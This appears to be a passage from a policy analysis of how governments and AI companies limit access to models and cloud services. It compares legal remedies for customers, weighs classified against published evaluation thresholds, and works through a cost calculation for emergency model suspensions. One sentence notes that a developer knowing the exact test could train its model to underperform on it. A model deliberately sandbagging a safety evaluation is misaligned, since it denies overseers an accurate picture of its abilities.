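The government doesn't appoint the auditor, so each company seems free to choose its own, and that auditor has a reason not to upset its client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to common accounting standards, while the accord sets no common method of testing.

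CNA (2026) reported that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards.

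Nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring a voluntary accord. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely claimed in public to have complied, because US law forbids deceptive business claims. The White House can apply pressure in other ways, as it did to Anthropic in June. But officials who punished a company for breaking a non-binding promise would be exercising the sort of unchecked power that limits on gatekeepers are supposed to prevent.

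### How the limits compare

The answers below are for a customer who has lost a service or had an application refused.

| Limit | Criteria published? | Notice to the customer? | Can the customer appeal? | Independent reviewer? | Service back in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | No | No, though some can complain of breaches | The Commission, then the EU courts | No |
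| Data Act switching rules | Yes | Covers switching, not a cutoff | Yes, to a national authority or court | Yes | For planned moves only |
| DMA duties for AWS and Azure | Yes, but not yet in force | No general duty | Can complain to the Commission | The Commission, then the EU courts | Unlikely |
| UK cloud commitments | Partly | No | Only over terms in a contract | The CMA, but not for single cases | No |
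| US state laws | Yes | No | No | State officials or auditors | No |
| Charters and model rules | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's promise | Yes | None promised | Some governments could sue | A court | Only if a judge acts quickly |
| Embedded evaluators | Not yet | No | No | Partly | No |
| White House accord | In outline | No | No | An auditor the company hires | No |

Publishing criteria is the easiest test to pass, and getting a service back in time is the hardest. The legal limits also give the gatekeeper better procedural rights than its customers have. Amazon and Microsoft could read the Commission's file on them and reply in writing before it made a decision, but a start-up whose account Amazon closes has no such right against Amazon.

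The law deliberately treats states and companies differently. Because people have long needed protection from the state, the law requires it to hear them before it acts, while mostly letting companies choose their customers. That makes sense when customers have other suppliers, but much less sense when a company has unilateral authority, because its customers are then in roughly the position of citizens facing a government, without the protections.

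### A regulator that could become a gatekeeper

A regulator with the power to overrule companies like Amazon or Anthropic could restrain them, but it could also use that power to exclude people, as the Commerce Department did when it suspended Fable 5.

How dangerous a regulator is depends a lot on which orders it can give. A regulator that can only order a company to restore a service can't shut anyone out by itself. The worst it can do to a critic of the government is ignore her complaint and let the company's refusal stand, which is favouritism but leaves her no worse off than if the regulator didn't exist. A regulator that can order a company to stop serving people is much more dangerous, because it can take away a service that everyone else was willing to provide.

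Safety sometimes requires the power to stop a service, so that power can't be abolished, but it would help to give the power to restore access to a different body. A safety regulator could order companies to close access and a competition authority or court could order them to reopen it, with a judge deciding quickly if the orders conflict. The EU gives both powers to the Commission, which can order Meta to readmit chatbots to WhatsApp and can order a developer to withdraw a model, although the EU's judges can annul both kinds of order.

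A strong regulator can also end up serving the companies it supervises. RUSI is more worried that the government will shape what the companies offer. Without a shared standard, each developer negotiates with officials alone, and a developer that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk cannot realistically refuse a "voluntary" request. A common published standard wouldn't remove that pressure, but developers could resist it more easily by all citing the same document.

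### Published powers and a classified threshold

The AI Act and Executive Order 14409 both let a government examine powerful models, but the act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is public and the order's is classified. RUSI considers this difference the main issue. It accepts that governments may need access to models but objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see.

The American approach has a practical advantage. A developer that knows the exact test can train its model to do badly on it, and publishing a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers.

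A government could keep that advantage and still publish its criteria, much as exam boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret. It could publish the kinds of ability it tests for, the score that triggers a review, how long the review may last and who may see the model. The tasks could stay classified, and a reviewer with a security clearance could check that officials had scored every company's model the same way.

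RUSI also asks whether the order's 30 days of early access is the minimum a security review needs or just the period that could be negotiated, and whether the access is limited to the ability under review. A published rule could settle both questions. RUSI concedes that standards bodies often move slowly, and suggests agreeing on a few basics now, such as published criteria for what triggers a review, and setting formal standards later.

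### Separating the rule, the approval and the appeal

Governments often divide this kind of work among three bodies. A legislature or agency writes the rule, a different office applies it to each applicant, and a tribunal hears appeals. Suppose a small water company applies for early access to a model that finds security flaws, and the approving office turns it down because its manager once criticised a minister. If the same office also wrote the criteria, it could add a vague requirement about "reliability" to make the refusal look proper. If another body wrote the criteria, the office has to name a published criterion that the company failed, and the tribunal can ask to see the evidence.

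An appeal can be possible even when the evidence is secret. In some national security cases, British courts use "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue for the person affected. Once they have seen it, they usually can't discuss the case freely with that person. This compromise is unsatisfactory, but it is far better than the present position of a hospital that hears nothing and doesn't know why.

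Separating offices provides little protection if their heads all answer to one president. The same is true of a panel that votes on whether to switch off a chip if one government controls most of the votes. Adding bodies can also make access easier to refuse. If the approving office, an intelligence agency and the developer must all agree before a customer gets access, any one of them can block it, and each can blame the others for the delay. It would be better to let one office approve an application and require the extra steps for a refusal.

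Separation would also not help customers if the tribunal took a year to rule. When nobody claims that the customer is dangerous, the simplest remedy for a refusal, as with licensed chips, is to keep the service running until the appeal ends. The provider would lose little, because the customer would still be paying. The hospital would keep its sepsis alerts and could prepare to move in case it lost.

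### When waiting is dangerous

The same rule could be disastrous in a real emergency. If attackers are using a newly released model to break into hospitals, a right to a hearing before the shutdown would give them several more days to do so.

A rough calculation shows when it is worth acting first. Suppose suspending a model costs its users *C* for each day they are without it, and leaving a dangerous model available does damage of *H* a day. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is genuine, suspending it immediately is better when

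*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that acting on a false alarm costs users $20 million a day (*C*) and failing to act on a real one causes $2 billion a day in damage (*H*). Officials should then act on any alarm with more than about a 1% chance of being right. If a hearing took three days and the chance was 10%, waiting for the hearing would lead to an expected $600 million in damage, while acting before it would cost users an expected $54 million. If the damage was $50 million a day instead, officials would need to be about 29% sure before acting.

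When the possible harm is very large, officials should be able to stop a service first and explain afterwards. They will often turn out to have been wrong, which makes quick review more important. A false alarm that lasts two weeks costs users $280 million, while one that an independent reviewer ends after three days costs $60 million. An emergency order could expire after a few days unless the reviewer confirmed it, and the rules could require officials to give the developer their reasons within a day.

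The reviewer would need to examine the damage estimate as well as the evidence that the danger is real. If nobody may question the estimate, an official can justify suspending almost any model by claiming a large enough figure. For example, if he claims that a model could do $200 billion of damage a day, he can justify suspending it on a 0.01% chance.
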